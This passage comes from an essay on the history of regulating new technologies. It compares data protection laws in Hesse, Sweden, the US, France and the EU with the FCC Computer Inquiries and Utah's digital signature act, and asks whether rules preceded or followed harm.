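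The best natural experiment came later, when the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended the rules of the 1930s to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen reported in 2006 that the companies most affected gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to similar companies already under the rules, from the first proposal until the law took effect. Investors apparently valued the information more than it cost. The law grew out of a study that Congress ordered in 1961, after the SEC caught two brokers rigging prices on the American Stock Exchange.

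## Why did data protection law arrive before a data disaster in some countries and after a scandal in others?

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people. The world's first such law took effect in the West German state of Hesse on 13 October 1970, and the first national one was Sweden's Data Act of 1973. Legislators passed both laws before any sudden event involving computer files had hurt large numbers of people in either place.

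### Hesse regulates its own computers

In 1965 the government of Hesse adopted a long-term programme, the Great Hesse Plan, and began collecting data on a large scale to guide its economic and social policy, according to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019). In December 1969 the state parliament set up a central computing office and regional centres for local authorities. Until then each branch of the administration had kept its own records, so well over 100 card files contained the same basic facts about each resident, such as name, address and date of birth. The new system would store these facts once for any authorised office to call up. By the end of 1971 computers were handling 157 administrative tasks fully and another 87 partly.

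Those figures come from the Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter's *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), the first annual report of the state's data protection commissioner, Willi Birkelbach. He thought the old duplication had protected people by accident. A tax office might know a woman's income and a health office might know her illnesses, but neither could see the other's records. Once the files were joined, she could no longer tell where her details went or why. Critics also feared that a government with its own data banks would know far more than the parliament that was supposed to control it.

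Government officials and legal scholars raised the alarm, not victims. In June 1970 the state government introduced a bill to supplement its six-month-old computing law, saying it was taking the initiative to prevent harmful effects. The Frankfurt law professor Spiros Simitis argued soon afterwards that safeguards must never be merely a late reaction to bitter experience. The parliament passed the bill that autumn.

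The act had 17 sections and applied only to public authorities in Hesse, because rules for private business would have conflicted with federal law or been easy to evade from a neighbouring state. Officials had to prevent unauthorised people from reading, changing, retrieving or destroying computer data. Residents could demand the correction of false data, and the parliament could request information from the computers as long as the information identified nobody. An independent commissioner, elected by the parliament, heard complaints and watched for any shift of power towards the government.

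This protection was fairly weak. The commissioner could question any office and recommend changes, but not give orders. Residents had no right under the act to see their own records, which made it hard to know when to ask for a correction. Roßnagel (2022), a later commissioner, recalled in his speech *Schlusswort* that Birkelbach had a technical officer, a senior civil servant and a typist. The state expected to spend about 80 million marks a year on computing.

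Birkelbach also opposed the common view that legislators should let the systems develop first. He argued that once the state had paid for the machines and reorganised its offices around them, the law would have to fit the computers, and some safeguards would cost too much to add. This argument was close to the dilemma that Collingridge described eight years later. The parliament knew that the act was incomplete, but preferred having it immediately to waiting for a perfect law that would come too late.

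Hesse replaced its data protection act in 1978, 1986, 1998 and 2018, according to *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2023) by Der Hessische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. A federal law made the first replacement necessary, a court ruling the second, and European legislation the last two. The usual objection to early rules is that they become obsolete, but Hesse was able to update its act. Romano's complaint that laws are hard to correct seems not to apply here, perhaps because the act mostly bound the state itself and no industry had built its business around the old version.

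Nobody had recorded a notable harm from the state's computers when the act passed, so it counts as anticipatory. It was also easier to pass than a law against a private industry would have been, because the government was regulating its own computers and wanted people to accept them.

### The Swedish census of 1970

In Sweden the state already assigned each resident a personal number, and a long-standing principle let anyone read most official documents. Computers made those documents much easier to copy and combine. In Gothenburg a private company used this principle to microfilm the details people had given the housing authority in the hope of getting a home, put them on a computer and offer them for sale.

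*When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) traces the law back to this case. Kurt Hugosson, a newly elected Social Democrat who had run the city's statistics office, raised it in parliament in 1967. The justice minister agreed that combining public records could expose people's private lives but did not propose immediate legislation. In January 1969 Hugosson and a colleague, Kaj Björk, asked for an inquiry, and in April the government appointed a committee.

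The public dispute began eighteen months later, when households had to return their forms for the census of October 1970. The questions were much like those of 1960 and 1965, but people now objected that landlords and caretakers collected the forms and could read them, and that Statistics Sweden, the government's statistical agency, sold personal data. Newspapers warned of a state like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. Opposition members put nine questions to the government, although parliament had approved the census without a floor debate. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which campaigned hard against the census that October, had run no articles on it during the election campaign a month earlier.

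Statistics Sweden then surveyed the public and found that only 13% had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, while 71% thought the census had been useful to society. But 35% saw a risk that the information would leak. The agency had an interest in reassuring answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how people felt, but they suggest that the press was more alarmed than its readers.

The committee existed before the dispute, but the dispute changed its work. Until October 1970 the members had concentrated on public access to computer records, and they had considered commissioning an opinion survey partly to start a debate about privacy. They then turned to privacy, and in May 1971 the government extended their mandate to cover the whole question of a data act, including private files. In spring 1972 the three non-socialist parties joined the Communists to stop funding for a central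 population register until a law was in place.

Parliament adopted the Data Act in April 1973, following the committee's draft closely. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file of personal data needed permission from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions and withdraw permission. The act covered only files kept "by automatic data processing" (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, *The Data Act 1973*, translation published 1996), so it did not cover paper card indexes. Files that parliament or the government created did not need permission, but the authorities had to ask the board's opinion.

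The government estimated that Sweden already had 4,000 such files and would add about 500 a year. Dealing with the existing files in one year of 250 working days would have meant 16 decisions a day. Sweden had to simplify the system in the 1980s.

In Sweden, a company had sold data that people gave for another purpose. The harm was small, and it had led to an inquiry before the census made the subject famous. Hardly any companies took an interest in the committee's work, which also helps explain the unanimity. Ilshammar describes the result as a compromise that restricted access to personal data, at least on paper, while letting the big registers keep growing. In his interpretation, the authorities needed rules to overcome resistance to computers.

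### Did the memory of Nazi registers do the persuading?

Hesse's early data protection law is weaker evidence that regulation can come before a disaster if its legislators were reacting to an older catastrophe. The Nazi census of 1939 asked people whether their grandparents were Jewish, and officials processed the forms with punch-card machines. In the occupied Netherlands, the Germans used an unusually thorough population register that recorded religion. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson wrote in 2001 that about 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians also attribute the difference to other causes, including the form of the occupation in each country.

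German officials often link data protection law to the Nazi period. In a statement for the fiftieth anniversary of the Hesse law, the data protection commissioner of neighbouring Baden-Württemberg recalled that the authorities had identified, classified and murdered people between 1933 and 1945 (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit Baden-Württemberg, 2020).

The historian Larry Frohman, in *The Politics of Personal Information*, sees West Germany's privacy laws mainly as a response to new technology that all Western societies shared. He accepts that the Nazi past was never far from people's minds and that experience of dictatorship made West Germans more sensitive to surveillance, but he thinks this history explains less than it seems to. He identifies a late-1960s plan to link local population registers through a national identity number as a direct catalyst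 for the federal law. Protesters who organised a boycott of the 1983 census often compared it with Nazi population policy, but he finds that their arguments were mostly about what computers could do.

The order in which countries legislated supports Frohman. Sweden, which stayed neutral in the war and was never occupied by Germany, had a national law four years before West Germany. The Dutch had suffered more from a population register than almost anyone, and they protested against their census in 1971 with the occupation in mind, but they had no general law on personal files until 1988.

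The memory of Nazism may have influenced data protection law more indirectly, through the constitution that West Germans wrote in 1949 as a rejection of Nazism. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court said that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity bars the state from compulsorily registering and cataloguing a person's whole personality. Birkelbach quoted the ruling at length. The court went further in December 1983, when it struck down parts of the census law and recognised people's right to decide what others may do with their data. That ruling forced West German legislators to revise their data laws, although no one had shown that the planned census had harmed anybody.

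### America drops one plan and then passes a law

The United States had an earlier warning than either Hesse or Sweden. In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a federal data centre that would preserve government statistics on computer tape and let researchers use them. The centre was meant for statistical work, but researchers could connect a person's tax, pension and census records only if those records identified the person.

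Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings on the idea, by then known as the National Data Center, in July 1966. Critics warned that the government would assemble a file on every American. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, said that separate computers linked by telephone lines could produce the same result without a central building. In 1968 a House committee recommended that work not proceed until the government could guarantee privacy, and the proposal died.

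The alarm stopped a project before it caused harm, but it produced no binding rule. Hesse built its computing centre and passed a law to go with it, whereas the United States cancelled its centre and federal agencies went on computerising their own files without a general law. In 1974 a Senate subcommittee reported that 54 agencies had 858 data banks with more than 1.2 billion records on individuals. Cancelling the centre had removed the most visible target but left these separate systems alone, so it did not fully address Baran's warning.

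Congress did regulate one industry in that period, credit reporting. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became law in October 1970, the same month as the Hesse act. Credit bureaus were selling inaccurate reports that could cause people to lose a loan or a job, so Congress was reacting to an existing problem, though not to a disaster.

The general law came out of an expert committee that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up in 1972 under Willis Ware, another computer engineer at RAND. Its report, published in July 1973, proposed a "code of fair information practices" with five principles:

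- An organisation must not keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what is in their records and how others use them.
- They must be able to prevent the use of information for a new purpose without their consent.
- They must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

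The Watergate investigations revealed that President Nixon's staff had tried to use tax records and federal investigators against his political opponents. Senator Sam Ervin, who led the best-known of those investigations, had been holding hearings on government files since before the Watergate break-in. Nixon resigned in August 1974. Congress passed the Privacy Act that autumn, and President Ford signed it on 31 December.

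In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the political scientist Priscilla Regan treats Watergate as the opening that let a long-debated idea become law in the Privacy Act of 1974. The act's main principles predate Nixon's fall, and his staff's abuses did not depend on computers, since an official could misuse a paper tax return just as well. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill would have created a permanent commission and covered private companies as well as federal agencies. The final act covers federal agencies, and Congress settled for a temporary commission to study the rest. People who think an agency has broken the rules generally have to sue it themselves.

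Watergate may have helped to narrow the law by making the government look like the main danger. Lobbying by companies is an equally good explanation, and both would have had the same effect. The scandal's influence on the timing is clearer. West Germany, Denmark, Norway and Austria all passed national laws in the next four years without a similar scandal, so Congress might well have acted anyway, but probably not in the last weeks of 1974.

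### France and the SAFARI files

On 21 March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde published an article by Philippe Boucher under a headline that translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". SAFARI, a project at the national statistics institute, would have put the register of individuals on a computer and let ministries use each person's identity number to connect their files. These numbers dated from 1941, when the Vichy government began numbering the population. Boucher also described the interior ministry's plan to combine some 100 million records from about 400 police files on a powerful new computer.

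The project had not yet harmed anyone when Boucher exposed it, and the outrage concerned what officials would be able to do with it. Within about a week the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, forbade ministries to connect their files without his approval. In November the government appointed a commission, which reported in 1975. The law followed on 6 January 1978, almost four years after the article. It created an independent authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which had to give its opinion before the state could set up a computer file on individuals. Private organisations had to declare theirs.

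This regulation came after a scandal but before a disaster. In 1970, before Boucher's article, the politician Michel Poniatowski had proposed a body to supervise computing, without success. The article tied a general worry about computers to a concrete project with a memorable name.

American critics had stopped a similar scheme in 1968 without getting a data protection law. Timing probably explains part of the difference. By 1974 French officials could study existing laws in Hesse and Sweden, whereas Gallagher and his colleagues had no examples. French ministers also still wanted to computerise their administration, so cancelling one project would not have settled the question for them.

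### Laws about one kind of record

After 1974 Congress wrote most of its privacy law one type of record at a time. In September 1987 Washington's City Paper printed a list of 146 films that the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented from a local shop. The list was harmless, and it played no real part in the Senate's rejection of Bork that October. But members of Congress rented films too, and their records could be exposed in the same way. President Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act in November 1988. It lets customers sue a shop that reveals what they have rented. An early version also covered library records, but its sponsors removed that provision after the FBI objected.

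The Driver's Privacy Protection Act followed a killing. In July 1989 Robert Bardo shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her door in Los Angeles. He had obtained her address through a private detective, who got it from California's motor vehicle records. California tightened its rules quickly, but Congress did not pass the act until 1994, as part of a large crime bill. By then supporters could cite other cases, including opponents of abortion who had used licence plates to trace doctors and patients. The act restricts the release of personal details from drivers' records, with more than a dozen exceptions.

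| | Video Privacy Protection Act | Driver's Privacy Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Publication of a judge's film rentals | Murder of an actress |
| Injury | Embarrassment at most | Death |
| Time from incident to law | About 14 months | About 5 years |
| Who sold or held the records | Video shops | State governments |

If severity determined how fast Congress acts, it would have acted faster on drivers' records than on video rental records. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that it mattered who could imagine being the victim and who stood to lose money. State governments earned revenue by selling drivers' records to marketing companies and insurers, while video shops had little reason to defend the right to publish what their customers rented.

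The incidents strongly shaped both laws. This is also the laws' weakness, because a disaster or scandal involving one kind of record tends to produce a rule for only that kind. A shop could not reveal that a customer had rented a film about cancer, but no similar federal law stopped a magazine publisher from selling a list of readers interested in the disease.

No comparable incident preceded the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced her first bill in 1995, while scientists were mapping the human genome. Patients told researchers that they avoided genetic tests because they feared losing their insurance or their jobs. That fear was harmful because people who refuse a test may miss early treatment. Cases of actual discrimination were rare. In the best-known case, the railway Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly ran genetic tests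 on employees who claimed compensation for wrist injuries. It settled with the government in 2002 for $2.2 million.

Business groups argued that Congress should not legislate against something that rarely happened. The Senate passed versions of the bill by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House leadership did not bring them to a vote. Democrats won control of the House in the 2006 election, and Slaughter became chair of the committee that decides which bills reach the floor. The House approved the final text by 414 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it in May 2008.

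The act bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information in most of their decisions. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where companies had a stronger financial reason to resist. It took thirteen years to pass. Its history shows that Congress can act on a feared harm without a disaster when support is wide, but that a few people who control the timetable can easily delay a law, as they did here until an election ended their control.

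### Did Snowden rescue the GDPR?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, published its proposal in January 2012. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council then had to agree to it. Members of the Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, many of them in language that companies had supplied.

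On 6 June 2013 EU justice ministers met in Luxembourg and failed to agree even on the opening chapters of the draft General Data Protection Regulation. The same day, newspapers were publishing the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. They showed that the agency obtained data from Google, Facebook and other American companies through a programme called PRISM.

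The Parliament's civil liberties committee approved its version of the regulation in October 2013, and the full Parliament did so in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The ministers agreed their position in June 2015, the institutions reached a deal that December, and the regulation became law in April 2016. It took effect in May 2018.

Two studies credit Snowden with a large part in this. Agustín Rossi argued in *The International Spectator* in 2018 that companies had been winning the fight to weaken the proposal until the disclosures made privacy a public concern. Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman asked in the *Journal of Common Market Studies* in 2019 why some of the world's richest companies lost. In their account, American firms lobbied effectively while few voters were watching. After the disclosures, they became a liability to their European allies, because a politician who repeated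 their arguments appeared to be helping foreign companies that cooperated with spies.

A draft of the law that leaked in late 2011 included a clause that would have stopped companies from giving Europeans' data to foreign authorities without a treaty or a regulator's approval. The Commission removed the clause before publication, after American officials had lobbied against it. The scandal led the Parliament's committee to restore it in October 2013, and a weaker version survives as Article 48. The Commission had also proposed a maximum fine of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Parliament asked for 5%, and the final law allows 4%.

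The evidence that Snowden made the law pass sooner is less convincing. In October 2013, the heads of government met in Brussels, days after the committee's vote and in the same week as reports that the Americans had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Even so, they postponed the deadline for the reform after Britain pressed for more time. The earlier directive took about five years, from 1990 to 1995, with no scandal of this kind, and the GDPR took a little over four. On those figures alone, Snowden's leaks could have sped up the law by about a year at most, although a regulation that binds 28 countries directly was harder to agree on than a directive for fifteen.

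The evidence that the leaks rescued the law is therefore stronger for its content than for its existence. Rossi, Kalyanpur and Newman each reconstruct one sequence of events, and nobody can observe how the negotiations would have gone without the leaks. Court rulings also pushed in the same direction. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telephone companies store customers' records, and it told Google to remove some search results on request.

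The law also did little about what Snowden had exposed. National security lies outside the regulation, so it does not govern European intelligence agencies, and it can't bind the NSA. As with the American drug law of 1962, legislators used anger about one problem to pass a solution to another.

### Why the countries differed

The political scientist Colin Bennett compared Sweden, the United States, West Germany and Britain in his 1992 book *Regulating Privacy*. He found that they had adopted nearly the same principles, including access, correction and limits on new uses. Experts from these countries knew one another, read the same reports and met in international organisations. The laws differed much more in how they made anyone obey:

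| Country | National law | Main way of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1973 | Permission from a board before a file could start |
| United States | 1974 | Lawsuits by individuals against federal agencies |
| West Germany | 1977 | An advisory commissioner for federal agencies, and officers inside companies |
| Britain | 1984 | Registration of computer users with a public registrar |

Bennett's comparison suggests that scandal was not the main cause. Britain held two official inquiries in the 1970s, but its governments acted on neither report. It passed a law in 1984 largely because the Council of Europe had opened a data protection treaty for signature in 1981. Companies feared losing trade if countries with data protection laws stopped sending personal data to Britain. In Sweden, a census had prompted the law.

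Regan's explanation of the American record resembles Olson's collective-action problem. Americans tell pollsters that they value privacy, but Congress has usually treated it as a right of the individual. Opponents of a privacy bill can then weigh one person's preference against a benefit to everybody, such as catching criminals or cutting the cost of welfare. In her account, organised interests often delay these bills for years and weaken them before they pass. She wants legislators to treat privacy as a public good, because a democracy needs people who can speak and associate without being watched.

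This explains the exceptions less well than it explains why Congress needed Watergate. The video law passed quickly partly because it fitted the individual view of privacy well and almost nobody lobbied against it.

Newman's 2008 book, *Protectors of Privacy*, describes how officials in the independent authorities created by the first laws, in countries such as France and West Germany, lobbied for more regulation. In 1989 the French authority, the CNIL, stopped Fiat's French branch from sending employees' records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company promised by contract to protect them. If other authorities did the same, they could interrupt business across the common market. The European Commission, which had been reluctant to legislate, proposed a directive the following year.

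Earlier laws, rather than a disaster, led to that directive, as they did to much of the financial regulation that Hail and colleagues counted. Hesse's act of 1970 probably contributed a little, because Simitis, who succeeded Birkelbach as the state's data protection commissioner in 1975, also worked on data protection for the Council of Europe and the European Commission. The United States did not create an equivalent authority in 1974, so it had no officials whose job was to ask for the next law.

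The United States has since had events that look more like data disasters. In 2017 hackers stole the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users without their knowledge, and Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Congress held hearings on both. After the Equifax theft it required credit bureaus to let people freeze their files for free, but it passed no general privacy law in response to either event.

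California passed a data privacy law in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, began preparing a ballot measure on privacy before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. He gathered enough signatures to put it on the November ballot, then offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a similar law by the end of June. The scandal made his measure more popular, and Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it. But the legislature acted within days because a law that voters adopt is hard to amend, and the companies preferred one that they could still lobby to change.

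## What made early regulation possible, and when did it fail?

Willi Birkelbach warned in Hesse that once the state had paid for its computers, the law would have to fit the machines. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the original wording of the other half, which is that before anyone has paid for a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it. An official may therefore suspect the right danger years ahead and still lose the argument to anyone who asks for proof. A disaster provides the proof, which is why the dilemma resembles the crisis theory. But Collingridge did not conclude that societies have to wait for a disaster.

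Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways around it. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open so that they could still drop one, and he preferred many small installations to a few huge ones. He also wanted decisions to be corrigible, so that people could find and undo mistakes cheaply.

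Some invented figures show why that helps. Suppose that controlling a harm late costs 100, while an early rule prevents it but costs 10 to undo if the harm was never going to come. The early rule is the better bet if the chance of harm is above about 9% (0.09 × 100 is roughly 0.91 × 10). If undoing the rule also costs 100, the chance has to be above 50%. Legislators who know little about a technology should therefore care a good deal about how easily their successors can change the rule.

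### The FCC and the computer

By the mid-1960s, companies had begun to share large computers by connecting to them over telephone lines. Computing was a competitive business, but most of the lines belonged to AT&T, a monopoly that the FCC regulated. The rules for a company that sold both computing and communications were unclear.

Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T, had been content with the monopoly. According to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, a young economist on his staff, Manley Irwin, kept telling him that computer users wanted to use the telephone system in ways AT&T had always fought. Strassburg set up a task force in 1965, and it soon had an example of this conflict. The Bunker-Ramo Corporation wanted to let branches of brokerage firms exchange share prices, orders and messages through its computers. AT&T and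 the telegraph company Western Union refused to provide the lines, arguing that switching messages between customers was a regulated business that Bunker-Ramo had no right to be in. Bunker-Ramo gave up and introduced a modified service in February 1966.

So some harm was on record, but only a handful of frustrated companies knew about it. Strassburg arranged for engineers, including Paul Baran, to lecture the commissioners. Baran also warned Congress about linked data banks in 1966. That November the commission opened a public inquiry into whether the Communications Act of 1934 should cover data processing. Strassburg recalled wanting a regulator to be "out in front, rather than trying to shovel up the mess."

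Learning enough to decide took more than four years. Dunn's *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services* counts more than 3,000 pages of submissions from over sixty organisations. The staff could not make sense of them and hired the Stanford Research Institute. Nobody at the commission could understand the institute's technical report, so Strassburg asked Baran to interpret it. Baran then had to stop advising the commission because AT&T had offered his own institute a contract. In practice, the early half of the dilemma means that few people understand a new technology and the companies involved want to hire them too.

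The commission reached its final decision on 18 March 1971, by four votes to three. It left data processing unregulated because many firms were already competing and nothing stopped others from entering the market. Message switching remained regulated, and services that combined the two were regulated or not according to their main purpose. Telephone companies could sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, which the commission called "maximum separation". Without this separation, a telephone company could overcharge rival computer firms for lines, or make its telephone customers subsidize its computing business. A company that lost $1 million a month on computing could recover the money by adding ten cents to each of 10 million monthly telephone bills.

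The decision is good but imperfect evidence against the crisis theory. The commission promised to leave the computer industry alone and imposed a new binding rule only on the telephone companies. A 1956 antitrust settlement already kept AT&T out of unregulated businesses, so the rule mattered more to smaller companies such as GTE, which challenged it in court. The court upheld most of the rule in 1973.

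The main-purpose test worked less well as telephone networks themselves came to run on computers. In 1980, after a second inquiry, the commission replaced it with a distinction between "basic" services, such as telephone calls, which only carry information, and "enhanced" services, such as voicemail, which also process or store it. A third inquiry replaced the separate subsidiaries with accounting rules and other safeguards. In 1996, Congress adopted almost the same distinction between services under new names.

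In 2005 the FCC freed telephone companies from the Computer Inquiry rules for broadband, and a statement issued with the order called the market "vastly different" from the one of thirty years earlier. But the rules' service categories still shape what the FCC can regulate. As Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) reports, a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that broadband companies offer only an "information service", the successor to the "enhanced" category, and that the commission therefore has no authority to impose net neutrality rules on them.

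Jason Oxman, a lawyer at the FCC, gave the agency's Computer Inquiries much of the credit for the internet. In *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999), he argues that data services would have been less flexible if the FCC had regulated them the way it regulated telephone calls. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, makes the weaker claim that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. Some contribution seems likely, but it is hard to isolate because the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for much of the early network. Oxman also thinks the internet might not have developed without the right to plug a modem into a telephone line. That right grew out of a Texas inventor's complaint about AT&T, which the FCC decided in 1968.

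### Utah picks a winner

Utah's legislators also acted without a crisis, but they wrote their solution into a statute. Their Digital Signature Act of March 1995 was the first comprehensive law on signing electronic documents.

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that she publishes. Her software reduces the document to a short string, the digest, which changes if anyone alters the text, and encrypts the digest with her secret key. The recipient decrypts it with her public key, computes the digest again from the document and compares the two. If they match, nobody has changed the document and the signer held the secret key. But a forger could publish a key under her name, so a "certification authority" checks her identity and issues a digitally signed certificate that ties her name to her key.

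The courts wanted the digital signature law most, because they hoped to accept documents electronically. They could already have agreed to use digital signatures by contract, but Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* reports that they were reluctant to sign a new contract every time. Bankers also supported the law, and nobody cited a wave of forged documents as a reason for it.

Biddle (1996), then a law student, examined the act in *Misplaced Priorities*. The act made a state agency the top-level authority, responsible for licensing certification authorities, and listed X.509, an international certificate standard, among those it was intended to implement. Licensing was voluntary, but certain legal presumptions in favour of a signature and limits on an authority's liability applied only if the authority had a licence. Biddle objected mainly to the risk for users. Someone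 who failed to take reasonable care of her secret key could face unlimited losses, whereas federal law capped a credit-card holder's losses to a thief at $50.

Utah officials were optimistic about the act. Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* lists Oregon, California, Chile and Germany among the governments using it as a model, and quotes the head of the state's technology commission: "Everyone is now saying the standard is in place." The state's digital signatures coordinator expected that big banks would certify keys for large transactions and that a corner repair shop might sell a customer a key good for $250.

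Utah's legislature had to change its Digital Signature Act almost at once. The first version let only lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and some public bodies hold licences, and in 1996 the legislature dropped that restriction while rewriting much of the act. *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) released the state agency from its duty to act as a certification authority. Two years later, a state office that funds businesses opened a service using digital certificates. *Utah Uses Digital Signatures To Secure Deals* (Bhambhani, 2002) reports that one rural business used the service in its first weeks and four more were expected to. When a senator proposed repealing the act, Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of the state, commented in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that this was "not a bad thing since it's not being used". The legislature repealed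 the act in 2006 with *S.B. 20*.

The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the failure to the technology never catching on in Utah and to laws that Congress and the state adopted in 2000, which favoured no particular technology. Under the state's version, any electronic signature satisfies a law that requires a signature, so few people had a reason to obtain a certificate. Udell's *Utah's PKI experiment* (2002) explains that shops had not created demand either because they did not want to slow customers down with another registration and, since the $50 cap protected cardholders, could treat fraud as a cost of doing business.

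The legislators had chosen a good technology. X.509 certificates now identify websites to browsers all over the world. But the act was mostly about people signing contracts, who use certificates far less than websites do. Critics at the time had worried instead that a law tied to one design would discourage better ones and enrich a few patent holders (FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* summarises their case). Hardly anyone came to depend on the law, so repealing it caused little disruption.

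### Learning before legislating

Utah lacked the kind of preparation that scholars of new technologies call anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by the political scientist David Guston, defines it as a broad capacity in society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, which means thinking through several possible futures; engagement with the public; and integration, which brings social scientists together with the scientists doing the research.

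The idea developed around nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. According to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, the American government's nanotechnology programme spent roughly $25 million over ten years on two university centres for studying the technology's effects on society. The programme asked for scenarios that scientists and citizens could argue about, rather than predictions of where the technology would be in twenty or fifty years.

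A country can have a great deal of anticipatory governance without any anticipatory regulation. Early regulation doesn't require much foresight either, since Utah passed its law with very little idea of who would use it. The FCC came closer to anticipatory governance in the 1960s, though it didn't use the term. It paid for outside studies and asked for comments twice before deciding, but it heard mostly from companies. Critics quoted by Guston object that nanotechnology is too vague to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so closely with scientists become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. A more practical worry is that studies and scenarios are not binding, so someone with legal power still has to act on them.

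### The cases side by side

| Technology | Rule | Year | Harm on record | Draft or model beforehand | Who pushed for it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Mainz edict | 1485 | Unapproved translations | None known | The archbishop | Method spread to the whole Empire |
| Printing | Venetian decree | 1517 | Bankruptcies, clashing monopolies | None known | City government | Needed two more laws by 1537 |
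| Printing | English Licensing Act | 1662 | Civil war | Decree of 1637 | The Crown | Until 1695, with a gap |
| Radio | British licensing act | 1904 | None notable | State control of telegraphs | Ministers | Still in force in the 1920s |
| Radio | Berlin convention | 1906 | A few refused or jammed messages | Protocol of 1903 | Germany, United States | Extended in 1912 |
| Radio | American licensing act | 1912 | *Titanic* | Treaty and Navy proposal | The Navy | Broke down in 1926 |
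| Radio | American Radio Act | 1927 | Interference | Bills in both chambers | Hoover, broadcasters | Re-enacted in 1934 |
| Radio propaganda | Geneva convention | 1936 | Munich broadcasts to Austria | Experts' text of 1933 | League of Nations | In force, with little effect |
| Finance | Bubble Act | 1720 | Some fraudulent promotions | Unclear | South Sea Company | Until 1825, rarely enforced |
| Finance | Kansas blue sky law | 1911 | Small frauds | Narrower state laws | Bank commissioner | Most states adopted similar laws |
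| Finance | Securities Act | 1933 | Crash, forged assets | British law, failed bills | President and Congress | Still in force |
| Computer files | Hesse act | 1970 | None notable | None | State government | Replaced four times |
| Computer files | Swedish Data Act | 1973 | Sale of housing data | Committee's draft | Members of parliament, press | Simplified in the 1980s |
| Computer files | American Privacy Act | 1974 | Watergate abuses | Expert code of 1973 | Senator Ervin | Still in force |
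| Computer files | French act | 1978 | None, but an exposed plan | Hesse and Sweden | Press, then a commission | Still in force, amended |
| Computing by telephone | Computer Inquiry | 1971 | A few blocked services | Staff task force | FCC staff | Revised, dropped for broadband in 2005 |
| Digital signatures | Utah act | 1995 | None | X.509 standard | Courts, bankers | Until 2006 |

Whether a rule came early seems to have had little to do with whether it lasted. Hesse's act and Utah's both came early, but only one has survived so far. Officials and insiders pushed for most of the rules that came before serious harm, which makes sense because there were no victims yet to demand them.

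### Eight conditions that might explain early rules

A small industry has little power to lobby against regulation. Hesse's act bound only the state, and few Swedish companies took any interest in the Data Act. But the FCC made its rule over the objections of some of the largest companies in the United States, partly because computer firms and their customers were on the other side. Baran told AT&T that these were the first opponents with enough at stake to keep fighting. Marconi faced similar opposition from German rivals in Berlin. A divided industry may therefore be as easy to regulate as a small one. Regulating an industry that hardly exists can be a drawback, however. Utah's signature law met almost no resistance because so few people had a stake in it, but for the same reason almost nobody was waiting to use it.

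Governments find it easier to regulate technology they own, with the British Post Office and the state of Hesse as the clearest examples. But American federal agencies ran their data banks without a general law until 1974, and American states sold their drivers' records. Ownership helps only if the government wants control, or needs the public's trust, more than it wants the data or the revenue.

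Rulers who feel threatened can regulate quickly, as the archbishop of Mainz did. Yet Coughlin's attacks on Roosevelt led to no rule. The archbishop answered to far fewer people than Roosevelt did, and no constitution protected the printers.

People can also apply a lesson from an older technology. Lord Stanley had the telephone monopoly in mind when he proposed radio licences in 1904. Licensing was an obvious remedy, and he ran the department that would issue the licences. The Dutch had a far worse experience to learn from, the wartime population register, but didn't pass a general data protection law until 1988.

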